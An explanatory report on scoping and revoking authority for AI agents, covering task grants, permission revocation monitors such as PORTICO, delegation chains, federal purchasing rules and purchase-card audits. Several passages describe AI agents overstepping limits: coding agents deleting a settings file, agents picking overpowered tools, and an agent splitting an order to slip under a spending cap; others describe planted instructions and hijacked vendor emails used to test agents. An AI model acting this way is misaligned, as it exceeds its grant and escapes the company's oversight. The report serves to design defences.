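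An imminent hazard is one likely to cause severe injury before anyone can finish investigating it. The maker can ask for a hearing after an immediate suspension, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime. If the cause is an open federal recall of the driving system, an immediate suspension covers only the recalled vehicles.

An emergency geofence withdraws the least permission. During a fire, an official can close a few blocks to driverless cars while the rest of the fleet keeps operating elsewhere. According to the DMV's press release, cars inside must leave and others must stay out, but the regulation's two-minute limit applies only to the manufacturer's instruction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area. An earlier draft prohibited cars from operating there, but the DMV changed it after commenters objected that it went beyond state law.

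An immediate ban on all driving in the area would have left cars already there unable to leave. A car that shut down in front of a fire station would be worse than one that drove away, so a car inside the zone needs enough authority to get out. Similarly, if a company revokes a purchasing agent's grant while the agent still has open orders to cancel, the company should let it keep the authority to cancel them or give that job to someone else.

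The Cruise case exposes a gap on the audit test that the 2026 rules only partly close. Every car must record sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision in read-only form, and the maker must keep the data for three years. But the Cruise car did further harm when it moved again after stopping, and a recorder that met only this minimum might have missed that movement, although the DMV can ask the maker for more data. A proposed change to the UN's technical regulation, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

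### Writing a domain for an office agent

Some of a purchasing agent's conditions are as easy to check as a speed limit, because software outside the agent can verify an order's vendor, price, product category, delivery address and time. A payment system can also block an order that breaks these conditions, whereas a road can't stop a car from leaving its approved domain. The emergency geofence is also easy to copy. If a vendor's website has been hacked, the company can remove that vendor from the approved list and let the agent keep buying from the others.

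Other conditions are much harder to sense:

- **Whose data it is.** A staff database can carry a label that marks it as confidential. An email about chair deliveries may mention a colleague's back operation without any label, and software would have to work out from the text that the information is sensitive.
- **Which purpose the data serves.** An agent might read home addresses to send chairs to remote workers or to give a vendor a mailing list. The request to read the file looks the same in both cases. The company can make the agent state a purpose, but then it is relying on the agent's own account.
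- **How reversible the action is.** A catalogue can record that a vendor accepts returns for 14 days. It can't record everything that might follow from an order, such as old furniture that staff throw away because the new desks are coming.

Driving conditions also involve some judgement. A car has to decide whether faded lane lines are a brief problem or a reason to stop, and its maker decides how much rain counts as light. But investigators can later compare the car's assessment of fog with weather records and other people's cameras. They have no similar way to check a judgement about purpose. A vendor's page, unlike fog, can also be deceptive, with false claims or hidden instructions, so the company should check each condition against records that vendors can't edit.

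For now, a company can avoid many of these difficulties by following the example of the airport shuttle. It can close off the agent's surroundings so that the hard questions seldom come up. A domain that most companies could write and enforce today might read:

> Between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. on working days, the purchasing agent may order from the company's internal catalogue without asking, for delivery to the company's own offices. Each item must cost less than $200 and be returnable for at least 14 days. The agent may read the catalogue and stock records, but not email or staff files. If any condition fails, or the ordering system can't verify it, the agent places no new orders, cancels any that the vendor has not accepted, and passes the rest to the office manager.

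The domain needs no rule about using home addresses, because the agent can't see any. The domain's last sentence defines the equivalent of a minimal risk condition. Before relying on it, staff could test it by removing an item's return period from the catalogue and checking whether the ordering system blocks the purchase. The company could also copy California's stages by having a clerk confirm every order for the first few months, and again for a shorter time whenever it adds a new category of goods.

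A closed domain also excludes much of the work a company might want a capable agent to do. Equipping a branch office, for example, may involve emailing new vendors, sharing floor plans and ordering custom furniture. The company can't list in advance every condition under which such actions are acceptable, but it may well be able to say what this one job requires.

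## Granting authority for one task

Equipping the branch office suits a task grant because the job has a clear purpose and an end. It also involves steps that the company wouldn't want to allow routinely, such as sending a floor plan to outsiders. With a task grant, the company can allow those steps for this job alone and end the permission when the office opens.

### Writing the grant

The company first states the purpose and the event that ends the task. Almost any purchase could help to "equip the branch office", so the company attaches a list of permitted purchases. It should choose an ending event that someone other than the agent can confirm, such as the office manager signing for the last delivery. It should also set an end date in case that event never happens.

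The company then lists what each step of the job reads, what it changes and who outside the company receives anything. Ordering made-to-measure desks, for example, requires one floor plan, contact with a furniture maker and a way to pay, but not the plans of other offices, the staff files or free use of the company's bank account.

Many online services don't offer credentials for those things alone. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to OAuth, the standard that websites commonly use when a user lets one program act in another. A user who wants an agent to send Bob $100 has to give it permission to make transfers, which covers any amount and any recipient. In the paper's proposed replacement, PAuth, the user's task is itself the permission, and each service works out from the wording which request to expect. If the task is to pay a quarter of a Citi balance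 from a Chase account, and Citi reports a balance of $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi but asks the user about one of $101. Citi signs the balance figure so that the agent can't change it. The agent keeps no permission after the task is done.

PAuth allowed all 100 legitimate tasks in Sharma and colleagues' tests and blocked all 634 improper requests, but it works only with services that adopt it and can run a language model. A company can get some of the benefit with its own software. OpenFGA's *Task-Based Authorization*, a guide to an open-source permission system, describes an agent that starts with no permissions. When a task begins, the company's software records which tools the agent may use and on what, and it can add an expiry time or a maximum number of calls. Later checks can confirm that the requesting agent is the one assigned to the task. When the task ends, the software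 deletes the records. This stops new orders but not orders a vendor has already received.

The company also has to decide how the agent may ask for more. The finished grant might read:

> For the task "equip the branch office", the purchasing agent may order the items on the attached list from the five vendors named there, arrange their delivery, and spend at most $40,000 in total. It may send the ground-floor plan to the two furniture makers on the list, but may read no other company files. It may pass parts of this task to other agents. If an item is unavailable, it may propose another vendor, and the head of facilities decides whether to approve the proposal. The grant and its payment card end when the office manager signs for the last delivery, or on 30 June if that comes first.

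A grant like this does well on both tests. The company can end it without stopping the agent's other work, and an auditor can compare each order with the list.

### Permissions that end before the task does

Even this grant is broader than necessary most of the time. The agent needs the floor plan only while it collects quotes, but it would keep access until the last chair arrives. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) uses its title phrase for permission that outlasts the part of a job that justified it. The paper presents PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools and removes such permission during the task.

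In the main example, the agent has to add an optional timeout (a limit on how long a program waits) to `src/api.py` and carry the change through to `src/serialization.py`. A contract written beforehand lists what the agent may use from the start (which Santos-Grueiro calls the initial envelope), what it may request, what ends each temporary grant, and what is forbidden throughout.

| What happens | How PORTICO responds |
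|---|---|
| The task starts | It gives the agent the API file, the matching test file and the command that runs the test |
| The agent tries to read some packaging notes | It refuses, because the contract forbids them |
| The agent requests the serialization file | It finds the file among those available on request, and issues a temporary grant |
| The agent reads and edits the file | It allows both |
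| The tests pass | It closes the temporary grant, which leaves only the initial envelope |
| The agent tries to use the old permission again | It refuses, because the grant has closed |

The temporary grant gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only for one file, one kind of access and a limited period. After the grant closes, the agent may still have the file's name, but it can't open the file with the name alone. A new grant requires a new event that PORTICO trusts, such as human approval. The agent also can't close or extend a grant by announcing that it has finished, because PORTICO relies on the results of tests that PORTICO itself launched.

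To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro built a second system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never revoked any. Across 10 runs, agents under both systems completed the task and stayed within its scope. When they later tried to reread something after its grant had closed, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts, while the other system permitted all 10. In six scripted cases that each used a temporary permission once and then attempted a write with it after closure, PORTICO allowed none of the forbidden writes and the system without revocation allowed all six. The counts were the same when a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, received a planted instruction to reuse an old permission to write files, alter version-control data or contact an outside server.

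These results show that revocation works as designed, but a system that never revokes was bound to fail the same checks. They don't measure how often an agent would reuse an old permission unprompted, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't offer them as estimates of real attacks. The tests were small and controlled. Most used 68 cases built for the purpose, and the main test on real software covered 14 contracts across eight Python projects. There, agents with full access finished all 14 tasks without doing anything forbidden, so PORTICO had no violations to prevent.

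PORTICO also removes closed permissions from the options the agent sees. In one set of cases, this reduced blocked attempts from 84 to 67 compared with a version that enforced the same rules but showed more options. In another set, it increased them from 39 to 48. Neither version let a forbidden action through, so the case for hiding options is much weaker than the case for closing grants.

Agents finish somewhat fewer tasks under this extra control. On 37 tasks built to test access beyond the starting files, agents restricted to their initial permissions succeeded in 21% of runs. Letting them request more raised this to 87%, still below the 97% they reached with a fixed, broader set of permissions. In tests on real projects, PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 combinations of contract and model, while the system without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early or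 offered no way to reopen it, and sometimes the model didn't request access again.

PORTICO also depends on the contract. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately listed the wrong file as available on request, the monitor let the agent read it. The paper doesn't measure how long a good contract takes to write, which a company would want to know before writing one for every job.

### Passing part of the task to another agent

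An agent can split its task and give the parts to other agents, as long as it respects attenuation. According to *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026), each handoff may only narrow the permissions and add conditions. For the branch office, a three-step chain might look like this:

| Step | From and to | Permitted effects | Spending limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head of facilities to purchasing agent | Order everything on the list and arrange delivery | $40,000 | 30 June |
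| 2 | Purchasing agent to furniture agent | Order the desks and chairs and arrange their delivery | $15,000 | 15 June |
| 3 | Furniture agent to delivery agent | Arrange delivery of the desks | $0 | 10 June |

Attenuation requires that each of the three grants allow only what the grant before it allows. The furniture agent can't buy printers, and the delivery agent can't buy anything. If an attacker hijacks the delivery agent through a vendor's email, they might change the desks' delivery date but could not spend the company's money.

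*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how software can check such a chain. When the delivery agent makes a request, the software starts with that agent's credential and works back towards the company. At each link it checks that the delegating agent signed the grant, that the grant is no wider than the one it came from, and that nobody has revoked it. The software repeats these checks for every request, so if the head of facilities revokes the furniture agent's grant, the delivery agent's next request fails too. *AGENTCAP* also limits how long a chain can be and which types of agent can delegate to which.

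These checks can be fast. *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system called cA2A, whose developers reported that checks took about 0.22 milliseconds per link. They also tested its narrowing rule on 5,400 generated chains.

According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), an agent can request the narrower credential from a central server or use a format such as Macaroons or Biscuits, which lets the holder make a more restricted copy without contacting the issuer. With a central server, the company can see each handoff as it happens. Copies made by the holder suit agents that work across several organisations, but the company may not learn of a handoff until someone uses the copy.

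*Bounded Agents* (2026) distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing the permissions along it. Existing standards can record who acted for whom, but they don't themselves calculate and enforce a smaller permission at each step. An auditor could use such a record to discover in July that the delivery agent had bought chairs in June, but the record alone would not have prevented the purchase.

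Attenuation doesn't protect a shared total either, because two agents can each stay within a narrower limit and together exceed the original one. Zhou and Zhang propose a shared record in which each agent reserves money before it orders. Checking the balance and reserving the money must happen in one step, or both agents could claim the last $5,000. They also want each order to keep the same identifier when an agent retries it, so the vendor can recognise a duplicate. But an agent that replans after a timeout may split the order or switch tools, and the identifier may no longer match.

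Agents are also poor at judging how much access to pass on. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as managers of sub-agent teams in 41 scenarios from fields such as law, medicine and business. It measured the share of files each sub-agent opened out of those it had permission to open. The best model, Claude Fable 5, averaged 49.2%. Even this figure may overstate how well it limited access, because sub-agents can open files they don't need.

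This makes permissions hard to learn from experience, because a successful run shows which files an agent opened but not which ones it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) therefore derived training examples from written procedures that state the tools and files for each step. Training on these examples raised one open model's score on the same measure from 35.4% to 59.5%, and the share of tasks it completed from 45.0% to 56.6%. A company with written purchasing procedures could use them in the same way to draft a task grant.

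An agent that is good at its own job may be a bad judge of other agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest limiting which permissions an agent may pass on, and having an outside verifier approve the transfer when the agent can't assess the recipient.

### When the task doesn't determine the permissions

All of this assumes that someone can tell from a task what it requires, which is often impossible at the start. Zhou and Zhang note that an agent may discover a resource or change tools only after seeing some results. The purchasing agent, for example, can't know which furniture maker it needs until it finds out who makes desks that fit the room. They suggest authorising exploration first. The company could let the agent read the floor plan and vendors' catalogues but contact nobody, and then issue the purchasing grant based on the plan it proposes, though this helps only if somebody reads the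 plan carefully.

If something unexpected means the agent needs more authority, it should have a way to request it but not be able to approve the request itself. PORTICO grants some requests automatically, but only those the contract allows, and it ignores the agent's reasons for asking. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that settles a choice within a grant from an instruction that would widen it. The agent can use the company's vendor directory to find an approved furniture maker's email address. If that furniture maker asks the agent to send the floor plan to an outside designer as well, the request may be sensible, but only the head of facilities can approve it.

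Another difficulty is that several plans can reach the same goal with very different access, as with the assistant that had to prepare a report. Zhou and Zhang state the aim as choosing a plan π such that

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

Here Π_q(g) is the set of plans that reach goal g to an acceptable quality q, A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the current grant. The agent should therefore look for a good plan that fits the current grant before anyone considers widening it. A company that grants only the permissions the agent's preferred plan needs can still grant too much, because a less intrusive plan might have worked as well.

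Many agents don't look for the less intrusive option unless prompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios, in which six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. Showing the agent how much authority each option requires might help, but it won't settle every choice. One plan may read confidential files inside the company while another sends less sensitive data outside, and the company has to decide which is worse.

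Vague tasks cause a different problem because they seem to permit almost anything. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) observes that users rarely list what is off-limits, so agents have to guess. In one of its examples, three of four coding agents destroyed an old settings file. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested agents on harmless but incomplete instructions for managing software systems and found consistent overstepping across agents and models.

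Sharma and colleagues reply that vagueness is a separate problem, since OAuth grants too much even when the task is as clear as "transfer exactly $100 to Bob". They are right, but this means their perfect test scores apply only to tasks whose meaning was clear. For other tasks, they suggest that the agent restate its understanding of the task and wait for the user to confirm it, as a travel agent reads back an itinerary. If the company had only asked the agent to "get the branch office ready", this step might have revealed that the agent was about to sign a cleaning contract.

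A company that gives agents hundreds of tasks a day will want a model to decide which permissions each task needs, and the model can misread the task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested two models on 100 task descriptions from an invented company with 15 possible permissions. RoBERTa-large, a small model trained for the purpose, granted an unnecessary permission on 23% of tasks and withheld a necessary one on 21%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model from 2025, granted an unnecessary permission on 42% and withheld a necessary one on 11%. Noyan decided beforehand that a usable system should withhold a necessary permission on fewer than 10% of tasks and also meet a standard for precision. Neither model met both requirements at any setting, although newer models may do better.

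Deriving permissions from the task still removed a lot of access. Fixed limits for each department eliminated 27.9% of the risk-weighted access that an agent with every permission would have, and adding the trained model raised the reduction to 84.4%. The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the benefit because it includes permissions that the model wrongly withheld.

When a permission is missing, the agent gets stuck and someone complains, but an unnecessary permission can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it. A company that adjusts its system mainly in response to complaints will therefore tend to grant too many permissions.

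One remedy is to treat the model's choice of permissions as a draft. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) have a model propose short-lived permissions, which a checker with fixed rules examines before the agent can affect anything. Noyan similarly adds a ceiling for each department and a list of forbidden combinations. Fixed rules can keep an agent working on a furniture task out of the payroll, but they probably can't determine that the task needs one floor plan rather than three. They also offer limited protection if an attacker rewrites the task description, because the model will grant whatever the altered task appears to need, up to the ceiling.

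### When the task doesn't end

A user who means to grant authority for one task can accidentally grant it for the agent's later tasks too. OpenFGA lets a user give permission for one task, for every task in a session, or for all of an agent's tasks across sessions. Someone who chooses "always allow" while ordering desks may be thinking only of the desks, but the permission also covers everything the agent later does with that tool.

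Recurring work requires a choice between a separate grant for each occurrence and one grant for a longer period. If the branch office orders paper every Monday, the company's software can create a new grant each week from a template, with that week's quantity and an expiry on Friday. A mistake can then waste at most a week's paper, and an auditor can match each order to its week. The company could instead tell the agent to "keep the branch office supplied during June". That purpose covers nearly anything an office uses, and the agent needs access all month because supplies could run out at any time. This grant differs little from an agent-wide grant that expires on 30 June, except that it names the office. The agent is also more likely to change during a month than during an afternoon, so the grant needs a transition envelope.

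The company could keep the month-long task and open a short grant inside it for each order, as PORTICO does for a file. Whether this is worth the extra work depends on the order. Tomašev and colleagues would give agents standing permissions for routine work that is low-risk and easy to reverse, and would limit sensitive access to the duration of the immediate task. By that standard, the agent should have the floor plan only while it collects quotes, but it could keep permission to buy paper. The company mostly cares that a paper order is for office supplies and that the amount is small, so it could base the permission on those facts rather than on the task.

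## How organisations delegate the power to sign

Employers already base permissions on such facts when they decide which employees may sign for the organisation. They set out the answer in a delegation-of-authority schedule, which lists who may make what kinds of commitment and up to what amount. A short one for the company with the new branch office might look like this:

| Role | Kind of transaction | Signs alone up to | With a second signature | Reserved matters |
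|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office manager | Office supplies and minor repairs | $1,000 | $5,000, with the head of facilities | Contracts longer than a year |
| Head of facilities | Supplies, furniture and building services | $25,000 | $100,000, with the finance director | Leases |
| Finance director | Any purchase in the budget | $100,000 | $500,000, with the chief executive | Loans and guarantees |
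| Chief executive | Any purchase in the budget | $500,000 | $2 million, with the board's chair | Buying or selling a business |

Reserved matters are decisions that a role may not make, regardless of cost. For example, the office manager can't sign a three-year coffee contract, even if it costs only $300 in total.

The schedule combines two units of delegation. Each row names a holder, as an agent-wide grant does, and then limits that holder to certain action classes, which are sets of actions the company treats alike because they share an effect, a target or a size. A separate register records who fills each role, so the company can end one person's authority without rewriting the schedule. An auditor can check any signed order against the signer's row. However, the limits apply to each order and not to the total, so an office manager could order $900 of paper every day for a month without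 breaking one.

### The contracting officer's warrant

The US government runs a much larger version of this system under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), its rulebook for buying goods and services. The council that issues the FAR is rewriting all of it. In 2025 the council began posting replacement text, which nearly all federal agencies have adopted, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). By late September 2026 the council had proposed eight of the 12 rules that would make the rewrite permanent, but had given no date for the final versions.

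Under Part 1 of the new text, *FAR Overhaul*, only contracting officers may sign, administer or terminate contracts for the government. The agency appoints each officer with a written certificate, usually called a warrant, which states any limits on the officer's authority beyond those already in law and regulation. Even with a warrant, an officer may sign a contract only after making sure that it has every required approval and that the money is available.

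An agency ends an appointment by letter, unless the certificate provides for it to end automatically. The termination can't be retroactive, so if the agency discovers on Friday that an officer has been signing bad contracts since Monday, it can't backdate the letter to cancel them.

Contracting officers often appoint a representative to monitor a contractor's work. The appointment has to state what the representative may do and for how long, forbid passing the authority on, and warn of personal liability for unauthorised acts. The representative may not change the price, quantity or delivery terms. The contractor receives a copy of the appointment, so it knows which of the representative's instructions it can't rely on.

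The FAR encourages agencies to give authority for small purchases, called micro-purchases, to the employees who will use the goods. These employees need a written appointment but not a warrant. The micro-purchase threshold rose from $10,000 to $15,000 on 1 October 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The government's *Table of effective dates for MPT and SAT* lists exceptions of $25,000 for certain purchases inside the United States and $40,000 for certain ones outside it.

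Part 12 of *FAR Overhaul* lets an employee make a micro-purchase without getting competing quotes if the price seems reasonable. The employee has to verify the price only if it looks suspicious or they don't understand the market, because checking every price could cost more than it saves. The rule therefore depends on the employee being able to recognise an odd price.

An AI agent can't hold this authority, because Part 1 reserves it for agency employees and members of the armed forces. The rules for AI that only advises a signatory are less settled. *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, October 2026) reported that no federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids.

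### Splitting a purchase to stay under a limit

Any limit on the size of a transaction gives people a reason to make transactions smaller. A federal employee who wants $24,000 of furniture could place two orders of $12,000 and avoid asking for competing quotes.

The older, codified *Part 13* explicitly forbids buyers from splitting a requirement above the micro-purchase threshold into smaller purchases merely to get under it. The replacement text is shorter and vaguer. Part 12 forbids dividing a requirement merely to use a particular procedure, but doesn't mention the micro-purchase threshold in that sentence. The new Part 13 in *FAR Overhaul*, which covers simplified procedures for noncommercial goods, mentions only a higher threshold. The practical rule seems to be the same, since the Defense Acquisition University, which trains military buyers, still lists splitting among the restrictions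 on micro-purchases in its *Contracting Cone*.

The word "merely" makes the buyer's motive matter. Two orders for chairs a week apart are acceptable if more staff joined in between, but violate the rule if the buyer planned both from the start. An auditor can ask an employee to explain the orders. An AI agent might try a $24,000 order, receive an error message about its limit, and place two smaller orders to get round what it treats as an ordinary technical problem. Its log might show no sign of an intention to evade the rule.

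A company would do better to write the ban on splitting orders in terms of effects. Its ordering system could add up all orders for the same need within 30 days and apply the limit to the total. Someone still has to define "the same need", but a shared cost code or delivery address will often be close enough.

The company must also decide how to value an ongoing commitment. Under Part 1, a transaction's value is its final expected value, including all options to extend it. A software subscription at $500 a month, with a one-year term and two optional further years, would count as $18,000. An agent that compares only the first payment with its limit could sign many contracts the company never meant it to sign.

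### What auditors found on government cards

Federal employees make many of their small purchases with a government charge card. In *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, tested how well agencies controlled these cards. It drew two random samples of 96 transactions each from the year to June 2006, one from all transactions over $50 and the other from those over $2,500, then the micro-purchase threshold. GAO asked for evidence that each purchase was properly authorised and that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods.

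| Sample | Transactions it represents | No proper authorisation | No independent receipt | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over $50 | More than 16 million | 15% (8–23%) | 34% (25–44%) | 41% (31–51%) |
| Over $2,500 | More than 600,000 | 35% (26–45%) | 30% (21–39%) | 48% (38–58%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which are wide because the samples were small. A failure meant that the agency couldn't produce the evidence, and many of the purchases may have been sensible. The General Services Administration, which manages the card programme, made this objection. GAO replied that without authorisation nobody has adequate assurance that a purchase served an authorised purpose. It also acknowledged that it couldn't tell from its work how much fraud there was.

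In a separate check for fraud and other misuse, GAO searched the card data for suspicious patterns. To find split purchases, it looked for several transactions by one cardholder with one vendor on one day. An employee of the Department of Agriculture had bought a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques because the price exceeded the limit for one. GAO's search was a reasonable way to catch people who split purchases in a hurry, but it would miss an agent that spread an order over three vendors or three days.

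Some controls improved afterwards. The General Services Administration and the White House budget office introduced training, monitoring tools and guidance. In 2012, Congress passed the Government Charge Card Abuse Prevention Act, which requires agencies' inspectors general, their internal watchdogs, to assess the risk of card misuse periodically and audit when necessary (Commerce Department OIG, 2026). Agencies that spend more than $10 million a year on purchase cards must also report violations twice a year.

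GAO's later report, *Government Purchase Cards* (2017), found fewer signs of trouble. GAO tested 300 micro-purchases from a population of more than 17 million in fiscal year 2014. It estimated that 22% lacked complete approval documents, plus or minus five percentage points, and found little evidence of improper or fraudulent purchases. The 22% isn't directly comparable with the earlier failure rate of 41%, because the 2017 review covered only micro-purchases and tested the approval process, whereas the earlier figure also counted missing evidence of receipt.

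The 2017 review excluded the Department of the Interior, which had given its cardholders blanket authority for most micro-purchases and so required no record of a request or approval. GAO recommended requiring such a record, but Interior refused, arguing that the extra work would cost more than it saved. GAO suggested a compromise of "broad, but not unlimited" authorisations in advance, which is close to what a company needs for an AI purchasing agent. Interior's objection is also weaker for software, since an ordering system can save the reason for each order at almost no cost.

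Recent reports each cover a single agency, and their findings are mixed. NARA OIG's *NARA's Purchase Card Program* (2025), an audit of the National Archives, listed a split purchase and a lack of approval among problems that an earlier audit had found. The Environmental Protection Agency reported no violations between October 2025 and March 2026, according to EPA OIG's *OIG Report to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). That result may reflect good control or poor detection. The micro-purchase threshold is now six times its level in GAO's 2008 review, so one employee can commit much more money without competing quotes.

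### General and special agents

Agency law, the body of rules on when one person's acts bind another, covers the position of the vendor, which a signing schedule leaves out. In agency law, an agent is a person or firm that acts for a principal. A general agent, such as a purchasing manager, has authority to conduct a continuing run of business, while a special agent, such as someone a family hires to sell its house, has authority for a single transaction. The *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), an influential summary of American law, relied heavily on this distinction. Its 2006 successor gives the distinction much less weight, but the two categories still describe the difference between a standing grant and a task grant quite well.

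A vendor that deals with a general agent can usually assume the agent has the powers that normally go with the job. Suppose a company privately limits its purchasing manager to $5,000 an order, and she orders $6,000 of chairs from a vendor that has no reason to know about the limit. The company will probably have to pay the vendor, though it can discipline the manager. Outsiders have less reason to assume that a special agent has wide powers, because a special agent's job is only one transaction.

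The rule behind the chair example is apparent authority. A principal is bound when a third party reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief comes from something the principal said or did. Giving someone the title of purchasing manager can be enough, and so can paying for her earlier orders without complaint. The agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority.

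Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If the company withdraws the manager's authority on Monday and she places another order on Tuesday, a vendor that has dealt with her for years may still hold the company to that order. The vendor can rely on her apparent authority until it has notice that her actual authority has ended, or until some other fact makes its belief unreasonable. Revoking a purchasing agent's credential cuts off access to the company's own systems but doesn't change what vendors believe, so the company should also tell the vendors, especially if the agent could place orders by email.

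Agency law also bars an agent, by default, from handing over work that needs judgement unless the principal consents, although local custom or the nature of the job can imply consent. The principal chose this agent for its judgement and may know nothing about the substitute. Attenuation limits how much authority a second agent receives but doesn't establish whether that agent is any good. The FAR instead makes each authority delegable unless the text says otherwise, but it forbids contracting officers' representatives to pass theirs on. Agency law's stricter default seems wiser for AI agents, because an agent can create a subagent in seconds and the company may never hear of it.

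These rules apply to software only by analogy. American law generally treats a computer program as its user's tool, not as a legal agent. A court might therefore treat an AI agent's order as the company's own act, which could leave the company with fewer defences than if an employee had exceeded her authority.

### When only actual authority counts

The US government gives its suppliers much less protection. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), Idaho farmers applied to a government-owned insurer to cover their spring wheat. They told the local agent that most of it was growing on land where they had already planted winter wheat. The agent assured them that the whole crop was insurable, and the insurer accepted the application. When drought destroyed most of the crop, the insurer refused to pay because a published regulation excluded wheat reseeded on such land.

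The Supreme Court sided with the corporation by five votes to four. A private insurer might well have had to pay, but the Court held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its representative lacks authority. The regulation bound the farmers even if they had never heard of it. Justice Jackson dissented, calling it absurd to expect farmers to study the Federal Register.

The government can still honour an unauthorised commitment through ratification, in which an official with the necessary authority approves it afterwards. Part 1 allows this only if the government received a benefit, the contract was proper apart from the missing authority, and the price is fair. A contracting officer must recommend payment and a lawyer must agree. The money must be available now and must also have been available when the employee made the commitment, so an agency can't use the next year's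 budget to pay for it.

A company could use similar conditions when its AI agent places a useful order outside its grant. As with a one-time approval, the record should show that the company ratified only that order.

A company can also use contracts to get closer to the government's position. It could tell vendors that an order is valid only if they have checked its code with the company's server. A vendor that skipped the check would then struggle to argue that it reasonably relied on the agent's authority, even for an order placed minutes after a revocation. Some vendors will refuse the extra work for a $40 order of paper. The company could reasonably accept the risk of unchecked orders for paper and insist on the check for furniture.

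### How far the comparison with employees holds

Organisations developed signing schedules for people who could lose their jobs. One Forest Service cardholder who embezzled more than $642,000 went to prison for 21 months and had to repay the money. But GAO testimony from 2004, published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, reported that the Defense Department had taken little disciplinary action over improper card purchases. An AI agent has no job or savings to lose, so any deterrent has to work on the people who own the agent and set its limits.

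People are also supposed to notice when something is odd. In GAO's 2008 review, a postmaster used his government card to pay for two internet dating services over 15 months. These were the only charges on his monthly statements in that period, yet the Postal Service authorised and paid every one. Another cardholder, who had to obtain competing quotes for three computers, asked the colleague who wanted them to supply two "higher priced" quotes from other vendors, so the file contained the quotes although nobody had looked for a better price. An ideal clerk who catches every oddity is therefore the wrong standard for a company's AI agent. The agent may be better than a person at noticing a strange charge, although an error in its instructions or model can affect every order it places.

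Speed is the larger difference. The Forest Service fraud lasted six years before a whistleblower reported it. An AI agent placing orders just under today's $15,000 threshold could spend the same amount in 43 purchases, perhaps within a few minutes. When people sign, the time each transaction takes is an additional, unwritten limit on spending. A company that copies a row of its schedule for an AI agent loses that limit, even though the text stays the same.

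However, software has an advantage in enforcement. GAO found that authorisation often failed because cardholders hadn't kept the documents, or because agencies had no controls to catch unauthorised purchases. An ordering system can refuse any order that lacks a recorded reason or exceeds a limit, whereas an employee can sign a contract beyond her authority. GAO argued that preventing misuse is cheaper and more effective than detecting it later.

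### Adding a cumulative limit

Because the agent's speed is not limited, the grant needs a cumulative limit on the total the agent can commit over a period. If the agent can place n orders of up to L dollars each in that period, a limit per order alone allows it to spend n × L. At $500 an order and 2,000 orders a day, that is $1 million a day. With a cumulative limit C, the most it can spend is the smaller of n × L and C. If C is $10,000, the agent has to stop after 20 orders of $500.

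The FAR has a close precedent in the blanket purchase agreement, a kind of charge account with a supplier for recurring needs. Each agreement must name who may place orders, the period it covers, and the limit for each purchase. The agency may also set a total for the whole period. Contracting staff review each agreement at least once a year. For an AI agent, the company should make the total compulsory and review the agreement much more often.

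If a $10,000 monthly limit resets on the first of each month, the agent can spend $10,000 on 31 March and another $10,000 the next day. A rolling limit prevents this by counting spending over the previous 30 days each time the agent places an order. The total should include orders the company hasn't yet paid for and those placed by any subagents. A cap on the number of orders is also useful, since 5,000 one-dollar orders would stay within the budget but overwhelm the people who handle deliveries.

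The company can start from how often someone will review the orders when it chooses C. If the office manager reviews them every Friday, C should be no more than the company could bear to lose in a week. A company that wants a higher limit can have the orders reviewed more often.

A cumulative limit would not have caught the postmaster, whose subscriptions totalled a little over $1,100. Catching losses of that kind requires GAO's second test, in which someone other than the buyer confirms what arrived. The purchasing agent should therefore not be able to mark its own orders as received. The person who opens the boxes can confirm that chairs and paper arrived. For software and other services that are not physically delivered, the company has to name an employee to confirm that somebody is using them.

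## Granting software agents classes of action

A signing schedule can sort purchases by price, but many of a software agent's actions have no price. Deleting a shared folder, emailing a customer or changing who can open a file costs no money, but may do more harm than ordering the wrong desks. A company can also give permission for these actions by class if it sorts them by their effects.

### Sorting actions into classes

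The company first lists the effects the agent can have. Tool names are a poor guide to these, because one email tool can search old messages, save a draft or write to every customer. Different tools can also have the same effect, so an agent with no email tool might send the same text through a form on a vendor's website.

For each effect, the company then asks whether anyone can undo it and how quickly (reversibility), whom it affects (reach), and how much money or data it involves (size). Surapani and colleagues would also consider whether text from outsiders influenced the request and whether the request is unusual for the agent.

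Finally, the company decides for each class whether the agent may act freely, must ask, or may not act at all. For the purchasing agent, the result might look like this:

| Effect | Can anyone undo it? | Whom it affects | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the catalogue and stock records | Nothing to undo | Nobody | Allow |
| Save a draft order | Yes | Nobody | Allow |
| Order returnable supplies under $200 from an approved vendor | For 14 days | One vendor | Allow |
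| Email a new vendor | No | An outsider | Ask |
| Order made-to-measure furniture | No | One vendor and the office staff | Ask |
| Cancel another department's order | Perhaps not | Colleagues | Ask |
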